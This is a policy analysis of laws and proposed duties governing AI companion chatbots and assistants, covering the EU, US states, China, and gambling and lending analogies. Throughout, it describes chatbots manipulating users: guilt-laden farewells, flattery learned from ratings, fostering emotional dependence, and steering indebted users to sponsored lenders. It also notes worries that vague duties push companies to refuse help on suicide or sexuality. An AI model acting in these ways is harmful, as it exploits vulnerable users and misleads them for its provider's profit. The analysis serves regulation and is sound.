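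## Laws that already restrict AI products: the EU, US states and China

Laws written for AI products are newer than Britain's gambling and credit rules, and most demand less. They typically require companion apps to respond to suicidal users and to remind people that they are talking to software. Few limit what a company may earn from someone in distress, and several of those limits protect only children.

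### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

The European Union's AI Act has banned a short list of practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) comes closest to a general ban on exploitation. It covers an AI system only if all of the following are true:

- The system exploits a vulnerability that a person has because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort that person's behaviour.
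- The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break this rule unintentionally, because causing the prohibited effect is enough. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's August 2026 revenue rate, 7% would be about $2.8 billion, more than ChatGPT would earn from advertising in a year at its pace before the holiday season.

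The AI Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include grief or loneliness. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude ordinary loneliness because anyone can experience it, not just a specific social or economic group. The same reasoning seems to exclude grief. Heavy debt and unemployment can count as vulnerabilities, even when temporary.

Some lonely people will qualify on another ground. An 80-year-old widow may be vulnerable because of her age, and severe depression may amount to a disability. A healthy man of 40 whose wife has just died could rely on neither ground, although the FCA would treat his bereavement as a cause of vulnerability.

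He may still have some protection under Article 5(1)(a), which covers everyone but applies only to subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commission's examples include chatbots that "exploit individual vulnerabilities to adopt unhealthy habits or engage in dangerous activities". A companion that claims to suffer whenever a lonely user says goodbye might fall under this ban if the harm were serious enough. The ban would be harder to apply to a model that had learned from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to flatter them, since the company could argue that nobody had chosen the technique.

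The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes both bans as meant to preserve people's ability to make autonomous decisions. Grief can impair that ability as much as debt can, so the list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(1)(b) is narrower than the ban's purpose.

### A payday lender under the EU rule

Debt is the easiest case to bring under Article 5(1)(b). Suppose a loan broker in Spain builds a chatbot and instructs it to promote an expensive lender, as researchers did in the 2026 tests. A user deep in debt asks how to pay the rent, and the chatbot recommends the lender without mentioning the sponsorship.

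The user's debts can count as an economic situation. The law firm Freshfields says that exploiting such a situation means objectively making use of it in a harmful way, and gives the example of insurers using AI to charge poorer customers higher prices. The ban can therefore cover ordinary commercial practices as well as scams.

Next, the chatbot must have distorted the user's behaviour through more than "lawful persuasion". Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system is transparent, allows free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. Hiding the sponsorship would count against the broker. A clearly labelled recommendation would be easier to defend. But in the experiment with e-book shoppers, labels had little clear effect on how many people chose a sponsored book, so the exception may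 protect some labelled recommendations that work about as well as unlabelled ones.

The harm must also be significant. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that financial and psychological harm both count, and that the Commission considers the harm's severity, scale, duration and cumulative effects, as well as the person's vulnerability. An unaffordable loan could meet this standard, but keeping someone in a chat for another 82 seconds would not unless it happened so often that the effects built up.

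The planned Digital Fairness Act might cover more of these practices. The Commission consulted on it in 2025, asking about dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the act could bind any company.

### Utah's limits on advertising

Utah has the most direct restriction on making money from what distressed people confide, but it applies only to mental health chatbots. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), known as HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025. It defines these chatbots as ones that hold conversations like those with a therapist, and that the supplier presents as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would see that way.

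Such a chatbot can advertise products in a conversation if it labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship, but the supplier can't use what a user writes to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise, or how to present it. The supplier also can't sell a user's messages or share them with third parties, apart from narrow exceptions such as information that a contractor needs to keep the service working. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is not human before first use, after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks.

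Suppose the divorced woman with $9,000 of card debt lived in Utah and told a therapy app about the debt. The app couldn't run an auction in which her debts made a loan ad more relevant. It could show her a loan ad only if it had chosen the ad without using her messages.

One important exception lets the supplier use her messages to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The supplier could offer her its premium plan on the night she writes that she can't stop crying, as long as it didn't tailor the offer to what she had written. For an app that relies on subscriptions, this may be the most valuable ad it could show.

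Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can make the supplier give up the money it earned. If an ad brings in 4 cents on average and each tailored ad counts as a violation, even a one-in-10,000 chance of the full fine would make tailoring ads unprofitable. The law gives users no right to sue.

HB 452 also gives suppliers a defence against certain claims under the state's professional licensing rules if they file a written safety policy and follow it. Among other things, the policy must describe how the supplier "prioritizes user mental health and safety over engagement metrics or profit". This requirement addresses the conflict of interest unusually directly, but filing is optional, and the defence doesn't apply to breaches of the advertising rules.

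The law leaves out most of the products people confide in. It may well cover a companion app that offers a "therapist" character. ChatGPT is a harder case because it is a general assistant, though many people use it for emotional support. The advertising limits would apply to it only if a reasonable person would believe that it can help manage a mental health condition.

### New York's reminders and California's right to sue

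New York's companion law has applied since November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) also requires that users be told they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and at least every three hours during continued use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*.

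These duties protect adults as well as children, but the reminder will probably have little effect. In the 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely have appeared. Some of the people in the New York Times's cases could see it, but a similar label made no real difference in the British experiment on political persuasion.

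California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has imposed similar duties since January 2026. Companies must tell users that a chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must publish their suicide protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break.

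The law's main innovation is to let users enforce it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Someone who expressed suicidal thoughts to an app that had no protocol could sue without waiting for a regulator, but would still have to show that the violation injured them.

SB 243 doesn't forbid apps from making users dependent, so users could not sue an app under it for doing so. An earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to a California Legislature committee analysis, but the final text does not. A company could give users in-app currency for returning every day, as Replika, Linky and Paradot did, without violating SB 243.

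SB 243 is broader than Utah's law in that it covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it probably covers ChatGPT, which people use for much more than work.

### The state laws of 2026

By June 2026, 11 US states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the number as 12 but names the same 11. All 11 states require some response to suicidal users and some reminder that the chatbot is AI. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require a response when a user threatens other people, and Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders.

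The newer laws place more limits on how companies make money, but mainly when users are minors. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546 will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law bans "manipulative engagement techniques" towards minors, including requests for gifts or in-app purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reports. Violations fall under Washington's consumer protection law, which allows courts to triple a user's actual damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

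California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, is the most detailed of the new laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main duties take effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires companies to limit under-18s by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications and long-term memory must be off by default, and only a parent can change these settings.

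Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- asking for purchases as necessary to keep the relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- flattering the child excessively;
- expressing romantic interest, or claiming to have emotions.

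This list covers much of what researchers found in companion apps, as well as the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its April 2025 update. A company can't use personal information from a child's conversations to target ads at the child, or sell the information it gathers about the child. But it can show age-appropriate ads based on a child's "expressed interest in goods or services" during a session. A 15-year-old who says she hates her skin and asks which cream to buy might still see an ad for one.

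Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence and $15,000 for an intentional violation. In the first worked example, late-night affectionate messages earned an advertising company $390,000 a year before legal costs. If 1,000 of the recipients were Californian children, penalties for negligence alone could reach $5 million. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue under most of the safety provisions, but a financial loss must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

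Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the text of the law, however, when a threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. This choice is sensible, since telling a parent could endanger some children, but a company could also choose the crisis line because it is simpler.

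Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The advertising limits will cost OpenAI little, because it already tries to keep ads away from minors. The time limits and the ban on emotional reliance may cost companion apps much more.

A company must either determine its users' ages by the methods the law sets out or apply most of the children's protections to everyone, including adults. Since these limits would reduce use and sales, companies have a strong reason to check ages. Once they do, a lonely 19-year-old has no more protection than before the law.

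Two details weaken the law's protections even for children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need independent safety audits until 2032, and Character.AI would have been exempt because its revenue was far below that threshold. The law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so there appears to be a six-month gap before the replacement duties begin in July.

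New York's legislature passed another bill on chatbots and minors on 5 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted that the governor would probably not act on any of the session's bills before the November election.

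### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, MultiState described comprehensive federal AI legislation as stalled. The most relevant federal proposals also focus on children. Senator Edward Markey wants to ban chatbot advertising to minors. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors.

Markey's ban would make OpenAI's current policy on under-18s a legal requirement that the company couldn't change, and would also apply to competitors that have made no such promise. It wouldn't affect ads beside an adult's conversation about debt or divorce.

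Lawmakers have reason to start with children, because age is much easier to define than a state of mind, and adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves whom or what they talk to. But many of the users in the worst cases were adults, whom an age limit doesn't protect.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules cover adults too and address dependence directly. Five government agencies issued the final Interim Measures for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't do this.

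The Measures forbid companies from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction. They also ban emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. That ban could cover an AI companion that pressures a lonely person of any age into buying gifts.

Translations differ on whether another important ban covers any one of three practices or only their combination. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists excessively catering to users, inducing dependence, or undermining their real relationships, which would make heavy flattery illegal in itself. Latham & Watkins use "and" instead of "or". Under that reading, regulators would have the much harder task of also showing that the flattery induced dependence and damaged the user's relationships.

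Companies have to watch for several situations and respond to each:

| What happens | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| The user shows extreme emotion | Reply in a calming way and encourage the user to seek help |
| The user is clearly at risk of suicide, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss | Intervene, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| The user shows signs of excessive dependence | Display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI |
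| The user has been on the service for two hours without a break | Remind the user how long they have been using it |
| The user asks to leave | Stop promptly, without continuing the conversation to keep them |

The Latham & Watkins summary lists the two-hour reminder among the duties towards users who show dependence. But the reminder applies to everyone who uses the service continuously, according to the full translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

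The exit rule directly addresses the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. A user can ask to leave by typing a keyword, so a companion would probably break the rule if it answered a recognised goodbye with "You're leaving already?" or with the hint about one more thing. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a user says only that they are tired, since that isn't plainly a request to leave.

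Including financial loss among the emergencies is unusual. A user who has just gambled away their savings would qualify, whereas most American laws cover only suicide, self-harm or violence. But the duty to contact someone means that companies must collect an emergency contact from users, and a person who knows that the app may phone their mother might hide the distress it is supposed to detect.

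The final rules are weaker in places than the draft of 27 December 2025, described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The draft required a human to take over the conversation in a suicidal crisis and banned chatbots from simulating an elderly user's relatives. The final version requires intervention, but not necessarily by a human, and bans virtual relatives and partners only for minors. A company can therefore sell an elderly widow a chatbot that imitates her husband, as long as it doesn't manipulate her or make her dependent.

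Fines are usually capped at 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The late-night messages in the worked example would still be profitable if the company paid the maximum every year. A bigger threat is that regulators can suspend new registrations or order the company to stop offering the service, and app stores must check the service's safety assessment before listing it.

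### How the laws compare

| Law | Who is protected | What triggers the duty | Does it restrict earning from distress? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | People vulnerable through age, disability, or social or economic situation | Distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | Yes, if the harm is significant | National authorities |
| Utah HB 452 | Users of mental health chatbots | Advertising to a user, or selling or sharing their messages | Yes, but the chatbot can advertise itself | State consumer protection agency |
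| New York companion law | All users of AI companions | Signs of suicide or self-harm; start of use and every three hours | No | Attorney general |
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties to minors | Signs of suicide or self-harm; risk of mistaking the chatbot for a human | No | Injured users |
| California Adam's Law | Under-18s | A child's use of the chatbot | Partly, through limits on ads, purchases and time | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents |
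| Washington HB 2225 | All users, with extra duties to minors | Suicide or self-harm risk; time spent; manipulation of minors | Partly, for minors | Attorney general; injured users |
| China's Interim Measures | All users of emotional AI services | Dependence, extreme distress, two hours' use or a request to leave | Yes, if the company manipulates users or induces dependence | Government agencies |

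Utah's law is the only one in the table that an outsider could apply without judging a user's state of mind or the seriousness of the harm, because it depends only on whether the company used someone's messages to choose an ad. China's rules cover many more products, but regulators must decide what counts as dependence or manipulation. A company has the same reason to interpret those words narrowly as a British bookmaker has to set a high threshold for harm.

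China's Measures generally prohibit a company from giving users' conversations to third parties without clear consent, but they don't expressly prohibit it from using signs of dependence to choose its own offers, a practice Utah partly restricts. Chinese regulators would have to treat such an offer as manipulation to stop it.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have mostly relied on older laws. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. This was one of the earliest actions against a companion app. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million for lacking a valid legal basis to use people's data, explaining its practices poorly and failing to check users' ages.

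The case was easier to win because the authority didn't have to prove that Replika had exploited anyone. But a company can correct this kind of breach and keep selling the same product to vulnerable adults, as with Sky Betting's cookies.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they profit from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The FTC used its power to study an industry, so it was not accusing any company of breaking the law. The orders are useful because only the companies know which features they tested and how much those features earned.

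According to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, Kentucky's attorney general filed the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company. The October action by eight states against OpenAI rests mainly on the company's safety claims. A state can win a case over misleading statements even where no law forbids the chatbot's design. But a company can avoid the next such case by promising less, without making its chatbot any safer.

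## Proposed duties for AI providers, tested against gambling and lending

Few current laws specify what a chatbot company owes an adult who is lonely, grieving or in debt, and who may be profitable for that reason. Legal scholars, computer scientists and campaigners have proposed duties to fill this gap. British gambling and lending are a good test of these proposals because regulators there have already seen which duties companies can evade and which affect their earnings.

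### A general duty of care

A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, propose one for companies that provide companion chatbots, and think the rules should also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. They compare the problem to pollution because the company gains from users' reliance, while any resulting harm falls on users, families and public services.

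Proponents want the duty to be open-ended, so that a company couldn't meet it just by adding a list of required features. This would help with harms that legislators haven't anticipated. For example, no statute mentions the AI boyfriend whose quarrels used up a woman's free messages, but a company that found this pattern in its records would have to address it.

The drawback is that companies can't know in advance exactly what the duty requires. Fraser and colleagues expect them to press for precise rules, as happened in Britain, where a planned broad duty of care for online platforms became a set of fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they comply. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes such duties. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) warns that vague duties would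 lead to frivolous lawsuits and push companies to block helpful material on suicide, eating disorders and sexuality. The concern applies to adults too, since a company that fears being sued over a conversation about suicide may end the conversation.

Financial regulation offers a compromise. The FCA's Consumer Duty is broad, but the regulator publishes guidance on it and enforces it, so firms can learn what it means without waiting for a lawsuit. Fraser and colleagues want something similar, with regulators and companies developing the guidance together. But most firms in the FCA's 2025 review couldn't show that they monitored vulnerable customers' outcomes effectively, and how well a broad duty works depends on the evidence the regulator demands.

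### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty is stricter because it requires the company to put the user's interests ahead of its own within the relationship. The legal scholar Jack Balkin based his version on the duties of doctors and lawyers, who learn things about people that they could use to enrich themselves. In *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, he argues that social media companies are in a similar position and should owe their users care, confidentiality and loyalty. These duties would bar the companies from using people's data to addict or manipulate them.

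Two features of Balkin's proposal would matter in cases like those of RTM and Character.AI. The duty applies whatever the user has agreed to, so a problem gambler's click on a consent box wouldn't settle whether the marketing was lawful. And a company could pass data only to someone who accepts the same obligations, so the buyer of a bankrupt chatbot company would have to accept them too.

Balkin would not ban targeted advertising, although he accepts that it creates a permanent conflict of interest. His critics Lina Khan and David Pozen think this makes his proposal unworkable. In *Symposium*, a post introducing their critique, they point out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders as long as advertisers are the only paying customers. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they also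 fear that the idea will make people complacent about the companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

These criticisms apply less to AI assistants than to Facebook. Advertising provides only a few per cent of OpenAI's revenue, so the company could afford to put distressed users first. Khan and Pozen also note that a doctor needs a patient's secrets to do the job, whereas Facebook collects far more data than a communications network requires. A chatbot is closer to the doctor, because it can't help with a budget without knowing about the debts. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the proposal failed for platforms because users did not delegate anything meaningful to them or trust them in the necessary way, whereas companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions. He would base the duty on how a company markets and designs its chatbot,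 what the chatbot claims to be, and how people rely on it. The duty of loyalty would forbid companies from taking kickbacks or exploiting emotional reliance, and they couldn't escape it through their terms of service.

Marks believes courts could start applying such duties now. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that judges would do this for AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, and want Congress to create the duty. It would require companies to disclose commercial relationships, avoid steering users against their interests, get informed consent before using their data for anything beyond carrying out their instructions, and get approval before certain high-stakes actions. *Designing Loyalty* answers the worry about shareholders by noting that healthcare and finance companies already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to investors.

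Their proposal covers an agent only when it acts on authority the user has delegated. It would protect a user whose booking agent buys the sponsor's $1,300 flight when a similar one costs $600, but not a widower who talks to an AI companion every night, because he hasn't asked the companion to do anything for him.

Loyalty also has to mean more than disclosure. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the example of a platform funded by payday lenders, which would have to disclose this to a user who asks about small-business loans. The chatbot could decline to answer if the conflict were harmful enough. Disclosure doesn't make a payday loan any less dangerous for someone who has just gambled away their savings, so a loyal company would have to refuse the sponsorship or keep it out of that conversation.

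### Limits on design and selling

Other proposals would regulate the product directly. *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* (Dignum, Ericson and Tucker, 2025) proposes ending conversations after a set time, limiting the number per day, erasing past chats and stopping chatbots from simulating empathy. Erasing past chats would remove the information that experimental models used to single out susceptible users. But a bereaved user would have to explain the death again in each new conversation.

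*Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, also supports time limits. Its model state law would ban human-like features for minors, including intimacy that grows with use or payment. The report calls for further protection for vulnerable adults, but in less detail.

In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) would prohibit undisclosed promotion in conversations that users understand as friendship or care. His example is a companion that responds to someone's low self-esteem by recommending a beauty product in the same sympathetic tone. He argues that European consumer law already provides a basis for action because it treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if this is likely to change what someone buys.

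That would leave a gap for upselling. A companion app can offer its premium plan to a crying user without hiding anything, because users already know the app sells subscriptions. A ban on selling to people in distress therefore has to cover the company's own products, and Utah's law doesn't fully cover them.

### What would an affordability check measure?

A lender can subtract a borrower's essential spending from their income and see whether the repayments fit. An AI provider can't use hours the same way, because the harm depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. Three hours a day with a chatbot might lead a student to fail their degree but only replace television for a housebound pensioner. In the 28-day trial by OpenAI and MIT, time spent accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialising changed, so a limit on hours alone would pick out many of the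 wrong people.

The FCA's affordability test suggests a better approach because it is based on whether borrowers can repay without missing other payments or borrowing more. An equivalent test for chatbots would be whether people can keep up their present use without losing sleep, missing work or neglecting people they want to see, and whether they could cut down if they tried.

The comparison with money still fails in several ways:

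- No agency holds a record of someone's friendships, and few people would want one to exist. A company sees only what happens in its own app.
- A lost pound is a loss, but an hour with a chatbot may be a cost, a comfort or both.
- Lack of human contact may be the reason someone uses a chatbot, not the result of using it.
- A lender can refuse a loan before any harm occurs. A chatbot company usually learns of a problem after the user has become attached, when withdrawing the product can itself do harm.

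For these reasons, a check on chatbot use, unlike a loan application, shouldn't end in refusal. Spending is an exception, because a regulator can limit how much a customer spends on messages or gifts in an app without measuring loneliness.

### A check that starts with the company's own selling

A workable check could begin with records that a company can produce with little or no reading of users' messages. It might apply when someone uses an app for more than three hours a day on ten days in a fortnight, uses it between 1 and 5 a.m. on five nights in a fortnight, or spends $50 in a month on messages and gifts. These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would need to test them. They should be the same for every product, because a threshold based on each app's own average would be most lenient towards the apps that people find hardest to stop using. Few ChatGPT users would reach three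 hours a day, but many Character.AI users might, since they averaged about two.

The app would then show three optional questions, in plain text and not in the companion's voice. Have you lost sleep over this? Have you missed work, study or time with people? Have you tried to cut down and found that you couldn't?

| Evidence | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The usage trigger alone | Stops ads, upgrade offers and messages inviting the user back; asks the three questions |
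| One "yes", or a trigger that lasts a month | Shows the user their own pattern of use and offers limits they can set |
| Two "yes" answers, or the user says plainly that they can't stop | Caps spending, offers help with cutting down, and gradually makes the companion less needy, with notice |
| Signs of immediate danger | Offers a crisis line at once; a trained person reviews the case before the company contacts anyone else |

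A Fudan University report proposes something similar, called "protective friction", for AI companions because their risks build up over time and a one-off disclosure can't deal with them.

Users could see why the app had flagged them and object. An objection would lift any limit on the user, though the spending cap would take a day to lift. A person would review disputed cases. The ban on ads and upgrade offers would stay for another month. Users could still buy an upgrade if they looked for it, so the ban would restrict only the company.

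Suppose Daniel, the gambler whose father died, also talks to a companion app from 1 to 3 a.m. most nights and spends $60 a month on message packs. The app stops offering him packs and asks about his use. He says he has lost sleep, sees that he was online on 19 of the last 28 nights, and sets the app to close at midnight. If he were instead a night-shift worker who used the app on his breaks, he could say so and keep using it.

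A usage trigger would miss someone who sends only four messages about the rent and then clicks on an ad for a loan. Protecting that person requires a rule about ads in that conversation, so software has to recognise distress from what people write.

### Why only one flag in eight is right

Acute crises are so rare that such software will make more mistakes than correct detections. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in acute crisis in a given week, the share that OpenAI estimated for suicidal planning or intent, and that a good detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

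| Out of 200,000 users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in acute crisis | 285 | 15 |
| 199,700 others | 1,997 | 197,703 |

The detector flags 2,282 people, and 285 of them, or one in eight, are in crisis. In general, the share of flags that are right is

b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

where *b* is the share of users in crisis, *s* the share of them the detector catches, and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags.

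With seven false alarms for every correct one, a step is worth taking if it helps a person in crisis more than seven times as much as it hurts someone flagged by mistake. Withholding ads easily meets this test, because a person flagged by mistake loses almost nothing. The company would lose little too, since the detector flags only 1.1% of users. If those users bring in as much as others, withholding their ads would cost about $23 million a year at ChatGPT's pre-holiday ad revenue of $2 billion a year.

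Sending the police fails the same test. With a billion weekly users, the company would wrongly report about 10 million people a week. Some would get a frightening visit, and others would stop confiding in the chatbot. Locking accounts would cut millions of people off from something they use for work or comfort.

A better detector helps, but for half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only one in 700 of the other users. For nine in ten to be right, the limit is one in 6,300.

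Adding a second check is more promising. If another detector were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, 93% of the people flagged by both would be in crisis, although requiring both flags would catch only 90% of people in crisis. In practice, both detectors would probably flag a novelist writing a suicide scene, so the second check should be of a different kind, such as asking the user or having a trained person read the conversation.

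The share of flags that are correct also depends on whether the detector assesses users or conversations. OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users, although Fraser and colleagues describe it as a share of interactions. If each user has ten conversations a week and a person in crisis reveals it in only one, 0.015% of conversations show a crisis. If the same detector were applied to each conversation, about one in 70 of its flags would be correct. Flags should also expire, because if false alarms fell at random, 41% of users who were never in crisis would be flagged at least once within a year.

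### Intimate data, used to protect or to sell

Detecting distress requires the same intimate data as exploiting it. A duty to detect distress might make a company start studying its users' state of mind when it otherwise wouldn't, and the company could then sell the results, as Character.AI's risk scores showed.

This is a smaller change for the largest companies than it seems. OpenAI already searches conversations for signs of distress. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an AI agent can infer financial distress or cognitive decline from data it gathered for unrelated tasks, so a company may learn this without looking for it. The law could still require companies to keep flags separate from advertising and sales, delete them after a few months, and never pass them to a buyer for other uses.

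A small app that keeps few records should have fewer duties. If it has no ads, paid messages or notifications, it has much less to gain from a distressed user, and the law could exempt it from looking for problems other than emergencies. Without that exemption, a rule meant to prevent exploitation would force the most private services to collect more data.

### Paternalism and access

Adults are entitled to spend their evenings as they like, even with a chatbot, and for some the alternative is worse. Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, asked small groups of queer people with technical backgrounds to examine hypothetical AI systems, including two chatbots. The four who examined an ad-funded chatbot worried that it would steer people in debt towards predatory loans. But the four who examined a mental health chatbot recognised that for queer people who can't safely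 see a therapist, the benefits of access might outweigh the harms. According to ITIF, shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans.

This is a good argument against daily caps and compulsory breaks for every adult, but a poor one against stopping a company from advertising to someone in distress, which takes no choice away from the user. In harder cases, Erickson suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is sudden or gradual, and whether it affects other people. A chatbot could explain the risks of vaping to someone who asks for advice on vapes, but refuse to help with self-harm.

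Companies may also say that they can't provide a free service without this income. This isn't convincing for ChatGPT, since removing ads for even 5% of its users would cost OpenAI only about 0.25% of its revenue. Companion app makers have a stronger case. Claypool cites industry data showing at least 337 revenue-earning companion apps, with projected total revenue of just over $120 million in 2025, or about $360,000 each. Few of them could pay for clinicians and a compliance team, and an app that closes abruptly may hurt the people the rules are meant to protect. This favours simple rules that cost little to follow, and a wind-down period for users who are already attached.

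### Moving to unregulated apps

Dignum and colleagues concede that the limits they propose may lead users to turn to unregulated providers. This risk is probably greater than in lending, where most people refused a payday loan didn't borrow from anyone else. Users can download another chatbot for free, and some who lost GPT-4o built their own versions.

How many users leave will depend on the rule. Users are unlikely to abandon an app because it stops showing them ads, but someone whose AI companion shuts down at midnight may switch to another within minutes. Similarly, a quick background check bothers gambling customers much less than a deposit limit does.

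Regulators can also put pressure on the businesses that distribute the alternatives. Australia's online safety code covers platforms where developers get AI models, including Hugging Face and GitHub, and requires them to enforce terms that oblige their customers to follow Australian law. Fraser and colleagues, one of whom has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator, recommend this approach to other countries. The approach won't stop someone from running a model on their own computer, but few lonely people will go to that trouble.

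### Removing the profit or demanding good conduct

Britain's cap on payday loans worked partly because it made customers who repaid late much less profitable. Anyone can check a loan against the cap, whereas checking whether a lender treated a borrower fairly takes an investigation.

An advertising ban could do the same for chatbots. In the invented example of late-night affectionate messages, the company made an extra $190,000 a year under advertising. If it couldn't show ads during the 4 million extra hours the messages caused, those hours would cost $200,000 in computing instead of earning a net $400,000. The feature would then lose $410,000 a year, and would lose money even if the company had no fear of lawsuits.

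That ban would do nothing about a subscription company, which profits when the messages stop people from cancelling. Each source of income needs its own rule:

| Source of income | Rule that would remove the profit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | No ads to users who show distress or meet the usage trigger | Distress that the company doesn't detect |
| Paid messages and gifts | A monthly spending cap | Spending spread across several apps |
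| Subscriptions | Easy cancellation, with no pleas from the companion | People who can't bring themselves to cancel |
| Investors who pay for growth | None that is simple | Nearly everything |

The case in the last row is the main reason to have a conduct duty as well. A company that hopes its user numbers will help it sell shares can gain from users' dependence before it earns anything from them. Only a duty that covers the product's design, such as a duty of care, would apply in this case.

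Lending also needed both a price cap and a conduct duty. The cap alone can't stop repeat borrowing, but without it the company has a reason to interpret the duty as narrowly as possible.

Courts can also take away profits after a violation. Claypool's model law would make a company hand over its gains from each violation and pay a penalty of up to $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. The penalties are essential because, if regulators catch one violation in ten, a company that only has to return its gains when caught can still expect to keep 90% of them.

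### What outside auditors would need to see

Most of these duties depend on information that only the company has. A former head of product safety at OpenAI, cited by Claypool, has proposed quarterly public reports on users' mental health. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to report incidents in which an AI agent causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. Both kinds of report would help, but neither would show whether a company earns more from people in trouble.

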